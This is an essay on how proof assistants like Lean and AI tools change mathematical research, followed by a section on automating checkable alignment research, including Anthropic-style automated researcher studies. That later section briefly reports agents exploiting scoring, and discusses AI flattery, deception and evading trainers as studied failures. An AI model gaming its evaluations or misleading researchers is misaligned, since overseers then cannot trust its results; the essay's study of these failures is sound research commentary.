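People who think that Lean could change which subjects flourish often point to Bourbaki, a secret society of mathematicians that formed in France in the mid-1930s. France had lost a generation of promising students and researchers in the First World War, and its textbooks were out of date. Bourbaki set out to write a better textbook and ended up producing more than 40 volumes. Its style, which spread almost everywhere, was to state results as generally as possible, leave out most examples and calculations, and give proofs as chains of deductions with little explanation of the ideas behind them.

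According to Quanta Magazine, algebra, topology and analysis flourished under Bourbaki. Algebraic geometry, which studies shapes defined by polynomial equations, became more reliable but less varied. It used to have a French style based on analysis and an Italian one based on geometric intuition. The Italian school made many errors and faded as Bourbaki's influence grew. Asok regrets the loss of such alternatives. Patrick Massot of Paris-Saclay University thinks Bourbaki's abstraction forces people to understand "what really makes things work".

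Combinatorics and graph theory, the study of networks, are more concrete and visual. Quanta Magazine reports that most prestigious institutions in the United States and parts of Europe sidelined them for decades, and that the two fields thrived only where Bourbaki had limited influence, as in Hungary. Béla Bollobás of Cambridge recalls that people saw graph theory as "the slum of topology".

In the article, the journalist, rather than a historian, links the low status of graph theory to Bourbaki, and does so cautiously. Bollobás confirms the low status but, at least as quoted, doesn't say that Bourbaki caused it. Leo Corry, the historian of mathematics whom the article quotes on Bourbaki, calls the style "very austere" and says nothing about combinatorics. The comparison with Hungary is suggestive, but Hungary may have had strong combinatorics for reasons of its own. The turn toward abstraction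 also extended beyond Bourbaki. Venkatesh describes how Emmy Noether's study of general structures replaced an older algebra of equations and algorithms, and how Bourbaki, Eilenberg and Mac Lane, and Grothendieck then rewrote the subject again. Graph theory might therefore have had low status even without Bourbaki. To find out, a historian could compare hiring and publication in different countries before and after Bourbaki's books became influential there.

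The weaker claim that rigour can make a subject harder to grasp has better support. The historian Jesper Lützen writes that nineteenth-century analysis, the theory behind calculus, became more rigorous and general but less elegant and simple, and moved away from intuition.

Venkatesh gives another example in which fashion may have led mathematicians to neglect good work. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a high school teacher, solved an old problem of Gauss using functions that Heinrich Weber had found convenient for calculating by hand. Mathematicians now mostly use a single, more elegant function called j. At √−11, the value of Weber's function is a root of x³ − 2x² + 2x − 2, while the corresponding equation for j has a constant term of fifteen digits. Heegner's proof relied on the relations among Weber's functions. Other mathematicians disregarded it until after his death. Venkatesh attributes this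 partly to imprecise statements in Weber's work and to Heegner being an outsider, and perhaps also to Weber's style having gone out of fashion. A proof assistant might have helped Heegner, because a machine check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how old-fashioned it looks.

Lean may not favour the same subjects as Bourbaki did. In Nee and colleagues' counts, combinatorics, which includes graph theory, was the field whose share of new preprints rose. If AI contributed to that rise, people who use machines are moving toward a subject that Bourbaki's style supposedly pushed aside. However, Quanta Magazine says Lean suits number theory and algebraic geometry better than graph theory, which would resemble Bourbaki's pattern, though this claim is separate from measurements of Mathlib's coverage.

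### Buzzard's and Massot's replies

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, one of Lean's best-known advocates, told Quanta Magazine that formalising "forces you to think about mathematics in the right way". Baez objected that there is no single right way. Bauer read the remark more generously, as praise for good organisation, abstraction and honesty about what one has proved.

Massot (2021), in *Why formalize mathematics?*, gives the clearest example of how this happens. A textbook may prove a fact about the limit of a sequence and leave the reader to adapt it to limits at a point, from one side or at infinity. Formalizers would have to prove each of the thousands of such variations separately unless they found a concept that covers them all. Bourbaki had already invented one, the filter, which is a rule that determines which sets count as large. For a sequence, a set of positions is large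 if it includes every position from some point on. Near a number, a set is large if it contains an interval around that number. A function tends to a limit if, for every set that is large near the limit, the inputs it sends into that set also form a large set. Bourbaki used filters sparingly and most mathematicians never adopted them, but Mathlib uses them everywhere.

Massot presents this as a gain in clarity, and it probably is. But it also fits Dick's description, since people chose the concept partly because the software made the alternatives laborious. Massot's reply shows that concepts chosen this way can be good, but not that they usually are or that Lean's users will notice when they aren't.

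Massot also says that formalizers want to give mathematicians more tools without taking any away. He wrote in 2021 that journals couldn't ask for a formal proof with every paper any time soon, because formalizing took too long and too little basic mathematics was available. Robin Adams went further in johncarlosbaez's thread, saying that nobody should ever be required to build formal proofs. This answers Baez, who can carry on as before, but it is less reassuring for Harris, because Massot's practical argument depended on formalizing being slow, and AI is making it faster. Harris also quotes Buzzard calling software such as Lean "part of the inevitable future of mathematics", which makes the freedom to refuse it sound temporary.

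Voluntary use doesn't protect diversity either, because people can all freely choose the same system. JacquesC2, a participant in the thread, said that Lean and Mathlib had come close to smothering everything else. Bauer answered that having several proof assistants has made mathematical thought more diverse and that Mathlib will soon be obsolete. JacquesC2 largely agreed about the long run, but thought resources were being concentrated in one system now and expected short-term harm. Riehl's suggestion that mathematicians use more than one proof assistant would address this directly, although she isn't sure how practical it is given how much effort formalizing takes.

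Massot is closer to the critics on the purpose of proof than one might expect. He says that checking isn't the most compelling reason to formalize. He hopes for documents in which readers can expand any step until they understand it. Authors could then explain their ideas more loosely, with the formal proof as a backup, and referees could concentrate on importance and novelty. Such documents would bring more people into the process that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis described. They wouldn't settle Venkatesh's question about what mathematicians should value, but they would make proofs more useful for understanding.

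By May 2026 Massot had become much gloomier. *AI and formalization* (Baez, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies will turn the area into "a giant radioactive wasteland" and that mathematicians will never get the understanding they hoped for. He advised young people to work on less shiny projects. Buzzard and Massot had argued that formalizing makes people think clearly, but this benefit depends on people doing the formalizing. If a company's AI has already formalized a famous theorem in code that nobody can follow, a mathematician can still write a readable version, but will get no credit for being first.

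## The case that cheap checking widens research

Massot was gloomy partly because he had expected so much from proof assistants. People who think easy checking widens research expect it to let strangers work together without vouching for one another, and to let researchers use sources that are often wrong and risk longer, bolder arguments. They also expect that, as the tools improve, researchers will be able to take up questions whose answers nobody could check before.

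### Working with strangers

No mathematician can check every result their work relies on. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, mathematicians tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. This is reasonable, but it disadvantages outsiders such as Heegner, whom a machine check might have helped.

Lean also lets one person divide a proof among people they have never met. The leader writes a blueprint, an outline that breaks the proof into small statements and shows which depend on which. Anyone can take a statement, prove it in Lean and send it back, and the leader doesn't have to read the proof. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University used a blueprint for the prime number theorem, which says that the number of primes up to x is close to x/ln x when x is large. Software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend proved some of the statements.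 In June 2025, participants in a New York workshop spent five eight-hour days on the rest, and Kontorovich added the last step.

Nobody doubted the prime number theorem, so that project mainly added material for later users. Erdős Problem 1196, however, had been open for 60 years when a 23-year-old solved it in early 2026 with ChatGPT and Lean. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* identifies him as Liam Price, an amateur. A certificate especially helps someone with no reputation, if other people already care about the question. It would help an amateur with a new concept much less.

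### Scholze's challenge

On 5 December 2020, the leading mathematician Peter Scholze challenged others to formalize a difficult theorem from his joint work with Dustin Clausen. Much of their theory depended on the theorem, and Scholze was unsure about part of the proof.

Volunteers took this on as the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Avigad describes their blueprint, which anyone could view online as a graph with boxes for definitions and circles for theorems. A blue border meant a statement was ready for someone to write in Lean, and a green border meant someone had written it. Background colours showed the same for proofs. Within six months the volunteers had verified the entire part that worried Scholze, and they finished the challenge on 14 July 2022.

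The work also produced new mathematics. Scholze's proof used a Breen–Deligne resolution, which describes a complicated algebraic object by a sequence of simpler ones. Mathematicians knew from stable homotopy theory, an advanced part of topology, that such resolutions exist, but the theory doesn't give an explicit one. The volunteers therefore listed the properties the proof needed and assumed them. Johan Commelin then realized he could write down a fairly simple object with all these properties. With this object, the proof no longer needed stable homotopy theory, and Scholze expected the object to become a standard tool.

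Scholze also said that he had not understood why his own argument worked until the volunteers had to prove Gordan's lemma, a known result about whole-number points in a cone. Take the pairs (x, y) of whole numbers with 0 ≤ y ≤ 2x. Each is a sum of copies of (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2). For example,

(3, 4) = (1, 1) + (1, 1) + (1, 2).

The lemma says that a finite list like this exists for every cone defined by finitely many such inequalities. Proving it in Lean took a lot of convex geometry, the study of shapes that contain the straight line between any two of their points. Through this work, Scholze realized that his argument turned a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about whole numbers.

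Avigad grants that people may understand any mathematics better if they spend enough time on it. But Commelin found his object because the volunteers had isolated exactly what the proof needed, which ordinary readers had no reason to do. The case also counts against the view that machine checking narrows research, because Scholze picked the theorem because it was important and he had doubts about it, and the volunteers then extended what Lean could handle. However, few mathematicians could persuade a team to spend nineteen months on their problem.

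### Using sources that are often wrong

In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich imagines an AI that gets each step of an argument right 99 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of getting through a thousand of them without a mistake is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004 percent.

If a checker rejects each wrong step immediately and the AI tries again, it finishes after only about 1,010 attempted steps on average. The checker also helps a person who would otherwise avoid long arguments for fear of a mistake on page 40. Kontorovich says he wouldn't rely on an AI that wrote 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct, because he would have to read them all to find the bad one. He says he would happily use one that wrote ten papers a year with Lean proofs, if he could read the formal statements himself.

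Some results can be checked without a proof assistant. The Jacobian conjecture is that a polynomial map can be undone if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. In July 2026 Alpöge posted a counterexample in three dimensions, a map whose determinant is always −2 but which sends several inputs to the same output. Monash Lens counts it among the recent discoveries of language models. The formula fits in a social media post, so other mathematicians could check it easily, however many wrong formulas the model might have produced first.

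The fullest account of ordinary research done this way comes from mathematicians who study phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a signal from measurements of its size alone. In crystallography, a detector records how strong the scattered waves are but loses their phase. In *Banach lattices and phase retrieval*, de Dios Pont, Liehr and colleagues (2026) describe about five months of using language models and Lean together. In March 2026 they were stuck on the main lemma for a problem they had worked on for a long time. GPT-5.4 suggested a strategy but got most of the execution wrong. They saw that the strategy could work, repaired the argument and had a Lean proof in under 72 hours. For another paper they needed a kind of topology that none of them specialized in. They found a counterexample with GPT-5.4 and trusted it because Lean accepted the proof.

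They say that formalizing also improved their mathematics. One of their proofs was so hard to write in Lean that they looked for another, and found a more elementary one, though it was perhaps less illuminating. They also discovered new examples when they rewrote the theorem from the topology paper so that people who aren't Lean experts could read its formal statement.

They are frank about the drawbacks. Most of the time the models produced nonsense, and one generalization took six weeks, about as long as they would have needed by hand. In one case they had a certificate within 48 hours but didn't feel they had a proof until they had gone back and understood the argument. They also say they deliberately picked problems whose statements and definitions would be easy to read in Lean. The narrowing view predicts this kind of selection, and here it happened in a group that is enthusiastic about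 the results. They don't want to limit themselves this way forever, so they are building a library of trusted definitions that will let them take on theorems with more complicated statements.

In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), Jason Hickey, a specialist in formal verification, reports a more ambitious project outside pure mathematics. He spent five weeks directing five AI agents that ran on consumer subscriptions. One agent coordinated, and the others handled mathematics, a compiler, chip design and evidence. They produced 73 headline theorems in Lean, a compiler and a small processor, whose design Hickey submitted for manufacture. The processor uses a theorem about switching networks that he published in 1990.

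Hickey read none of the proofs. For each result, the agents were to supply a formal statement S, a proof of S, and a simpler statement S′ with a proof that S implies S′. If Lean accepts both proofs, S′ is true, and a reader can rely on it without understanding S.

Over two weeks of the mathematical work, Hickey's log numbered the errors that Lean or the agents caught up to 256, with one number skipped. They included outdated citations and claims that went beyond the measurements behind them. He reports that no incorrect proof entered the record, but he points out that Lean makes this impossible, so it isn't evidence of how good the agents were. The number of other errors that everybody missed would be more informative, but a log of caught errors can't include it. In the first version of the chip that Hickey submitted, only 288 of the 902 one-bit memory cells came from designs that Lean had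 checked, and the agents wrote the other 614 directly. He calls the project an existence proof and doesn't claim that other people could repeat it.

### Questions that come within reach

In September 2025 Kontorovich couldn't even state most of the theorems that interested him in Lean, let alone prove them, because the libraries lacked so much. He feared that this would never change. Suppose that mathematics grows like e^(δt) and formal libraries like e^(εt), where t is time. The size of the libraries relative to mathematics then changes like

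e^((ε − δ)t).

If δ is larger than ε, the ratio of the libraries' size to that of mathematics shrinks toward zero, even though the libraries keep growing. Kontorovich thought δ was larger, "as far as I can tell", but gave no measured rates. With invented rates of 5 percent a year for mathematics and 3 percent for libraries, the ratio halves every 35 years. Kontorovich hoped AI would make the libraries grow faster. If it raised their rate to 25 percent while mathematics stayed at 5 percent, a library a hundredth the size of mathematics would catch up in about 23 years.

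Progress has been fast since then. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes an AI system that formalized a counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which OpenAI had announced in May 2026. It reports that the formalization is 14,831 lines long and assumes two earlier theorems without proving them. That June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had guided ChatGPT to a version that assumed only the axioms. But AI also speeds up the writing of ordinary papers, as the one-third rise in mathematics preprints suggests, so δ may be growing along with ε. A library can also get much longer without covering any new subject.

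### Scoring work that has no right answer

Most research questions have no formal statement that a proof checker could verify. Some of them can still be scored with a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain. Du and Chung's list of findings is one such rubric, and GPT-5.5's marks using it were similar to those of experts.

But that list came from a published paper, so people had already decided which findings were worth having. Nobody has such a list for an open question. A rubric could instead include general virtues, such as clear definitions and a reply to the strongest objection, but a dull essay can have all of these, and they may miss what makes an original essay valuable. Kallel and El Louadi note a similar limit in tests of autoformalization. These tests compare an AI's translations with pairs of informal and formal statements that people have already matched, so they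 can't certify a translation of a new question.

A developer could drop the list and ask several models for their overall verdict. If each model misses a certain kind of error one time in five, and the misses are independent, all five miss it with probability

0.2⁵ = 0.00032,

or about once in 3,000 cases. If they all have the same blind spot, the probability stays at one in five, and adding more judges doesn't help. de Dios Pont and colleagues ran into something like this when five agents certified essentially the same argument and it turned out to be completely wrong. One incident doesn't give us an error rate, but it occurred in mathematics, where people can eventually show beyond dispute that an argument fails. If five models had approved a bad philosophical argument, it might have been much harder to find out. Developers would need to compare the scores with expert judgement for each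 new kind of question, and do so again once models have been trained to score well.

### The reading that remains

The main objection to the widening view is that when checking takes no effort, people have more to read. Kallel and El Louadi compare the number of results a laboratory can produce with the number experts can judge. If one certified result costs *g* to produce, a laboratory can produce its budget divided by *g*. If experts in a field have *H* hours and need *a* hours to judge what one result means, they can judge *H*/*a* results. AI pushes *g* toward zero, but *H* and *a* barely change. With 100 hours and 5 hours per result, experts can judge 20 results whether AI produces 20 or 2,000.

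The share of results that anyone has judged then falls from 100 percent to 1 percent. But experts still judge 20, and the field gains if they can choose the most interesting 20 out of 2,000. It loses if they spend their time sorting through all 2,000 or arguing about results that few people wanted.

Kallel and El Louadi's evidence is a contrast between two releases by OpenAI. The first was the unit-distance counterexample. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number is at most n^(1+o(1)), meaning that the exponent gets as close to 1 as you like when n is large. OpenAI's model found arrangements where it doesn't, built from number systems of higher and higher dimension f. Each arrangement has at most A^f points, and twice its number of unit distances is at least B^f, where B is larger than A and neither depends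 on f. So the exponent is at least log B/log A, which stays above 1 however large f gets. In one worked example it exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess refutes the conjecture.

That example comes from *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which simplifies the proof and appeared on the day of OpenAI's announcement. It has nine authors, not the five that Kallel and El Louadi credit. They traced the main ideas to earlier work and showed that the model's argument was more complicated than necessary. Will Sawin, for example, saw that one prime number was enough where the model had used many. They probably had more than a day to work on it, since Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that OpenAI had privately asked several of them to verify the proof. OpenAI lists five later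 papers by other researchers that followed from the result, including a disproof of the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. Optimists hope for this sort of widening, but it came from people reading the proof.

The ten results of August 2026 had Lean certificates, and OpenAI said it took responsibility for their correctness. It put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. The disputed result concerns Connes's conjecture about von Neumann algebras, which can be built from any group. Different groups can give the same algebra. For example, the binary numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11 form one group if you carry when you add and drop anything beyond two digits, so 01 + 01 = 10. They form a different group with the same algebra if you don't carry, so 01 + 01 = 00. Connes conjectured that this can't happen for groups that meet two extra conditions. One is that every element x except the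 identity has infinitely many conjugates, the elements gxg⁻¹ for g in the group. OpenAI's construction uses carrying to make two infinite groups different while their algebras stay the same.

The critic, J. L. Nielsen, claimed that one of OpenAI's groups fails both conditions. According to *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想* (梦晨, 2026), he argued that the Lean steps meant to establish the condition on conjugates deal with a related object, not the group itself. He also wrote his objections in Lean, so both sides had code that compiled. Kallel and El Louadi report that an OpenAI mathematician rebutted him, that other people found an apparent error in his group theory, and that his institution seems to exist only as a website. On 13 September, the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) shared an abstract of the critique that still described the conjecture as open.

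The evidence now favours OpenAI. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, gives a different counterexample, which he found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and checked himself. If he is right, the conjecture is false even if OpenAI's groups fail as a counterexample. Zhou also describes those groups as meeting both conditions, and the reference site MathWorld treats OpenAI's counterexample as valid. But neither is the published specialist audit that Kallel and El Louadi asked for. An audit wouldn't settle every complaint either, since Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that some mathematicians objected to how OpenAI did the work.

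Kallel and El Louadi think the two releases fared differently because experts read the first and an AI agent reviewed the second. That is probably part of the reason, but they are comparing a single result with the most disputed of ten, whose statement is also harder to read. Anyone can understand a question about points one unit apart, while the Lean statement about Connes's conjecture needs 22 definitions of its own. Another of the ten, about colouring networks, needs only three. If experts are short of time, results with simple statements will tend to win acceptance first, which gives researchers another reason to prefer questions that are easy to state.

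Even when hardly anyone doubts a result, mathematicians can still have a lot of reading to do, as with the Navier–Stokes solution of September 2026. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford says it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks the proof could advance the field after "some serious re-writing". OpenAI has since set up an independent group of mathematicians to help review new results and make them known, but the group will have no say in how fast OpenAI produces them.

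## The case for automating checkable alignment work first

OpenAI's proofs have given mathematicians more to read, but people who hold the third view expect machines to take checkable work off researchers' hands, leaving more time for everything else. The case comes mostly from alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that the field has far more promising directions than people to follow them. Time spent on well-specified problems therefore leaves less for vaguer, riskier ideas that need human judgement. "If we can hand off the former, we free ourselves for the latter," they write.

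Anthropic has published two large experiments on whether machines can do the well-specified research. Even if machines did it perfectly, the plan could still fail because of how people use the time they save.

### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorted research by how people can evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate is research that tries to improve a number. For example, researchers who want a model to flatter its users less can measure how often it flatters them, change the training and measure again.

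Normal science, such as most of biology and physics, takes more judgement. A biologist has to ask whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means, but can usually test rival interpretations with more experiments. Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment research in this category, including work that looks inside a model to find out how it produces an answer.

In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal proofs help much, so people can only think and argue. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. His examples from alignment include descriptions of how an AI might come to threaten people and overall arguments that a system is safe. He thinks people have a weak record of judging such work, because they often disagree about it and the disagreements are hard to resolve.

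Whether Carlsmith calls research conceptual depends on the available evidence, however much thinking the work took. Relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough, but physicists could test its predictions, for instance about Mercury, so Carlsmith doesn't call it conceptual research. Questions can also become easier to test. People could once only argue about whether an AI might deceive its trainers, but some models are now capable enough for researchers to run experiments on this.

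One critic objected that normal science depends on conceptual thinking too, citing two figures for how quickly nerve cells reabsorb a chemical signal, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating both experiments would give the same two figures. According to the critic, the shorter one actually measures how fast the chemical leaves the gap between cells, not how fast the cells reabsorb it. Carlsmith replied that once somebody suggests this, an experiment can probably test it. The critic answered that people can check a mistake that an AI points out, but they can't check its assurance that nothing is missing. That seems right, and it matters for any plan to let machines improve a metric unsupervised, since a machine could keep improving the wrong one indefinitely.

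### Using experiments to automate arguments

Carlsmith assumes that people will need conceptual research to build very advanced AI safely. He worries that they will be too slow to do it all themselves once AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. So he wants AI to do conceptual research too, but people would have to know when to trust its work. He proposes automating empirical research and using it to learn when that trust is justified.

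Researchers could, for example, insert errors into philosophical arguments and count how many a person catches with an AI's help. They could ask AIs to forecast events in a simulated society and then run the simulation. Or they could train an AI on easy physics problems, see how well it does on harder ones, and use the pattern to estimate how it would do on problems nobody can check. People can evaluate the results of all these experiments. If AI systems could do empirical research as well as the best human experts, they could run huge numbers of such experiments and invent new ones.

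The difficulty is getting from questions people can mark to questions they can't. Somebody already knows how to recognise an inserted error. An AI that has learned to write what looks right to people would do well on easy problems, where what looks right usually is right, but could fail on hard ones. This failure doesn't require deception, and Carlsmith treats AIs that deliberately mislead researchers as a separate danger.

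He is "cautiously optimistic" that people can build an AI as good as the best alignment researchers without first making major conceptual advances that they can't test. He doesn't say that anyone should stop doing conceptual work in the meantime, and he thinks each kind of research can help the other. He also thinks people may need to slow AI development to leave enough time.

Carlsmith's argument starts with machines that can do normal science, including interpreting experiments, but in both of Anthropic's experiments the machines mainly had to improve a number.

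### Learning from a weak teacher

Wen and colleagues gave AI agents a problem that resembles people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A small language model acts as the teacher and labels examples, often wrongly. A larger model, the student, learns from those labels. The aim is to get the student as close as possible to the accuracy it would reach with correct labels. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

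PGR = (achieved − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

Here "weak" is the teacher's accuracy, "ceiling" is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels, and "achieved" is its accuracy when only the teacher's labels are available. Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, the ceiling is 80 percent and the student reaches 64.6 percent. Then

PGR = (64.6 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.23.

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the teacher's mistakes did not hurt the student's performance.

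In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 0.97. In the example above, that would mean an accuracy of 79.4 percent. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

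Each agent started with a different vague hint, such as reweighting the data. The agents could read one another's findings and submit predictions for scoring any number of times. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents without separate hints soon settled on similar ideas and did less well, but still scored almost three times as high as the people.

The comparison favors the agents because they could invent methods, while the two people tuned existing ones. The agents also had more time, since two people working eight hours a day for a week would have put in only 112 hours. But agents are useful because people don't have to work the other 700 hours.

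One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.78, corrects the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher prefers reply A and is right about 70 percent of such cases, but the larger model, before any training, gives A only a 20 percent chance of being better. If the two make their mistakes independently, the probability that A is better is

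(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37.

So the corrected label leans toward B. The method trains the student on these corrected labels, uses the student's predictions to improve the corrections, and runs this cycle twice.

Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks, in which the models had to judge whether mathematical answers and computer programs were correct. According to Anthropic, the better method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in code. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but worsened performance in code.

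Wen and colleagues also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. They explain that the model's own preferences on this data were too weak to correct many labels. In the example, if the larger model had given A and B equal chances, the answer would have stayed at 0.7, which is the teacher's opinion. They suspect they drew out the model's preferences badly by only asking it to answer A or B. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but others scored higher, so we can't tell from this trial how the method that reached 0.97 would have done.

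Anthropic chose this problem partly because a solution might help to automate research that is hard to check. People judging a research plan are a bit like the weak teacher, since they are often right but make mistakes. If a method could turn flawed judgements into good ones in any field, it could train agents to assess research that has no score, which would be a practical version of Carlsmith's proposal. But calculating PGR requires correct labels, to measure both the ceiling and the student's performance. Without them, researchers can't calculate whether the method worked, and they can't assume that it did, because the results in code were mixed.

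### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a broader test. It covered ten ways AI models misbehave, such as flattering users, saying things they privately treat as false, and obeying cleverly disguised harmful requests. For each failure, a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a training method to reduce it in a small open model. Each attempt used about half an hour of training on one chip.

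Chen and colleagues measured each failure with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had closed:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the model's score before the new training. This works like PGR with a perfect score as the ceiling. They then took the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises a method for neglecting any one benchmark. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third gets

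(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4,

or 40 percent, although the ordinary average is 57 percent. If it makes no progress on the third benchmark, it gets zero. They also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

The best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, with the least progress on flattery and the most on exploiting a loophole in a goal. For all ten failures, the best method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most of the gains carried over to Petri, a tool in which one AI invents situations to provoke the bad behaviour and another judges the conversation. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

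Using several benchmarks mattered. Chen and colleagues ran three extra teams that each worked on a single benchmark for disguised harmful requests. All three teams raised their benchmark score, but their winning methods made almost no difference, on average, to three benchmarks they hadn't worked on.

Even with several benchmarks, a large gain in benchmark score could come with a smaller gain in conversation. The best method against deception closed 82 percent of the benchmark gap. On Petri's scale, where 1 is safest and 10 is worst, the model improved from 7.5 to 5.7. That is about 28 percent of the distance to 1, though the two scales may not be comparable. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking did just as well in conversation, with 5.4. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of two failures this way, which they say is too few to show that further progress on the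 benchmarks is useless.

The check on other abilities was also loose. Chen and colleagues report in the web version that instruction-following scores fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The samples were too small for the check to reject drops of that size. In both studies, some agents exploited the scoring, and the researchers excluded the cases they caught.

In a further experiment, closer to practical use, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the result closed 65 percent of the safety gap on Petri, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This is more encouraging than the half-point gain in the earlier study. But Petri wasn't an independent test here, because the agent was working to improve the model's Petri score, and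 the test covered only the ten chosen failures.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers to propose training methods. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30, covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. An agent cost about $4 an hour in language-model use, and a researcher cost $150.

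The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, which is a large part of normal research. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on other abilities and improved the safety score. If the researchers had seen those results, they might have found a way to fix an idea. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it was probably luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the results as a direct comparison.

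Anthropic is less careful in its short account of the study. It reports that automated researchers closed 85 percent of the deception gap and human researchers closed 20 percent. The paper gives 82 percent for the agents' best method, and the human figure appears to be an average over ideas. The best human idea closed at least half of the gap.

Human ideas didn't help the agents either. Chen and colleagues gave the agents a researcher's idea in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. That result favors handing over this kind of work completely. However, the agents began every run with a survey of published research. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a run on flattery, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. This was a single run, but it suggests that the agents were already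 getting much of people's knowledge from the literature. They also stayed close to the literature in the main run on flattery, where 98 percent of their methods followed one published approach. If people stopped publishing such methods because agents had taken over, the agents might have less to build on.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Chen and colleagues name several things that their benchmarks miss. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they seemed too minor in weaker models to need one, though they could be dangerous in stronger models. For these failures, agents have "nothing to hill-climb against". Other failures may appear only when an AI works on something for days, which makes each test slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements last after extensive further training on other tasks. They regard all their scores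 as proxies for how a model behaves in real use.

They suggest training a model to predict new failures, and building a program that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a benchmark. That would make more of the problem checkable. Somebody would still have to notice the failure and realise that it matters.

They also worry that slow tests will hold back alignment research more than capability research, where feedback is easier to get. This is a problem for the third view even if the agents save people time. If the agents speed up capability research more than alignment research, people will have less time before they need answers to the harder questions.

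### Where the saved hours go

Both teams chose problems that a program could score. Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" for the first study, and that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat. For the second study, Chen and colleagues wanted failures that already had benchmarks. They also thought work on such failures was safer to automate, because researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had argued that human judges can miss an AI's mistakes on fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success. These reasons are sensible, but we can learn little from the two studies about how agents would do on vaguer problems.

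Neither study measured what people did with the time the agents saved. Wen and colleagues say they spend far less time understanding and checking the agents' ideas than they would spend coming up with them. They also say they put a lot of effort into making the tasks hard to game. They don't report the hours for any of this, so the net saving is unknown.

Both groups give the vaguer questions less prominence when they describe what people should do next than in their opening argument. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to become designing evaluations, which means finding measures that agents can improve without exploiting quirks in the data. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents look for promising methods, and people refine those methods. Under both plans, people would be busy preparing or finishing checkable work.

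Some of that preparation is hard to check. Writing a good benchmark for deception requires deciding what counts as deception, and a program can't score that decision. But the purpose is still to make more problems checkable, so questions that nobody knows how to score would get no extra time. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, already accuses his field of avoiding its hardest problems.

Wen and Kirchner worked on both studies. The first, in April 2026, dealt with one problem that had a score, and the second, four months later, dealt with ten more. This is the closest either study comes to evidence about where researchers' time goes, and it counts slightly against the third view. The evidence is very weak, though, because testing a promising result more widely is good practice, and both researchers may have spent time on conceptual questions that these papers don't mention.

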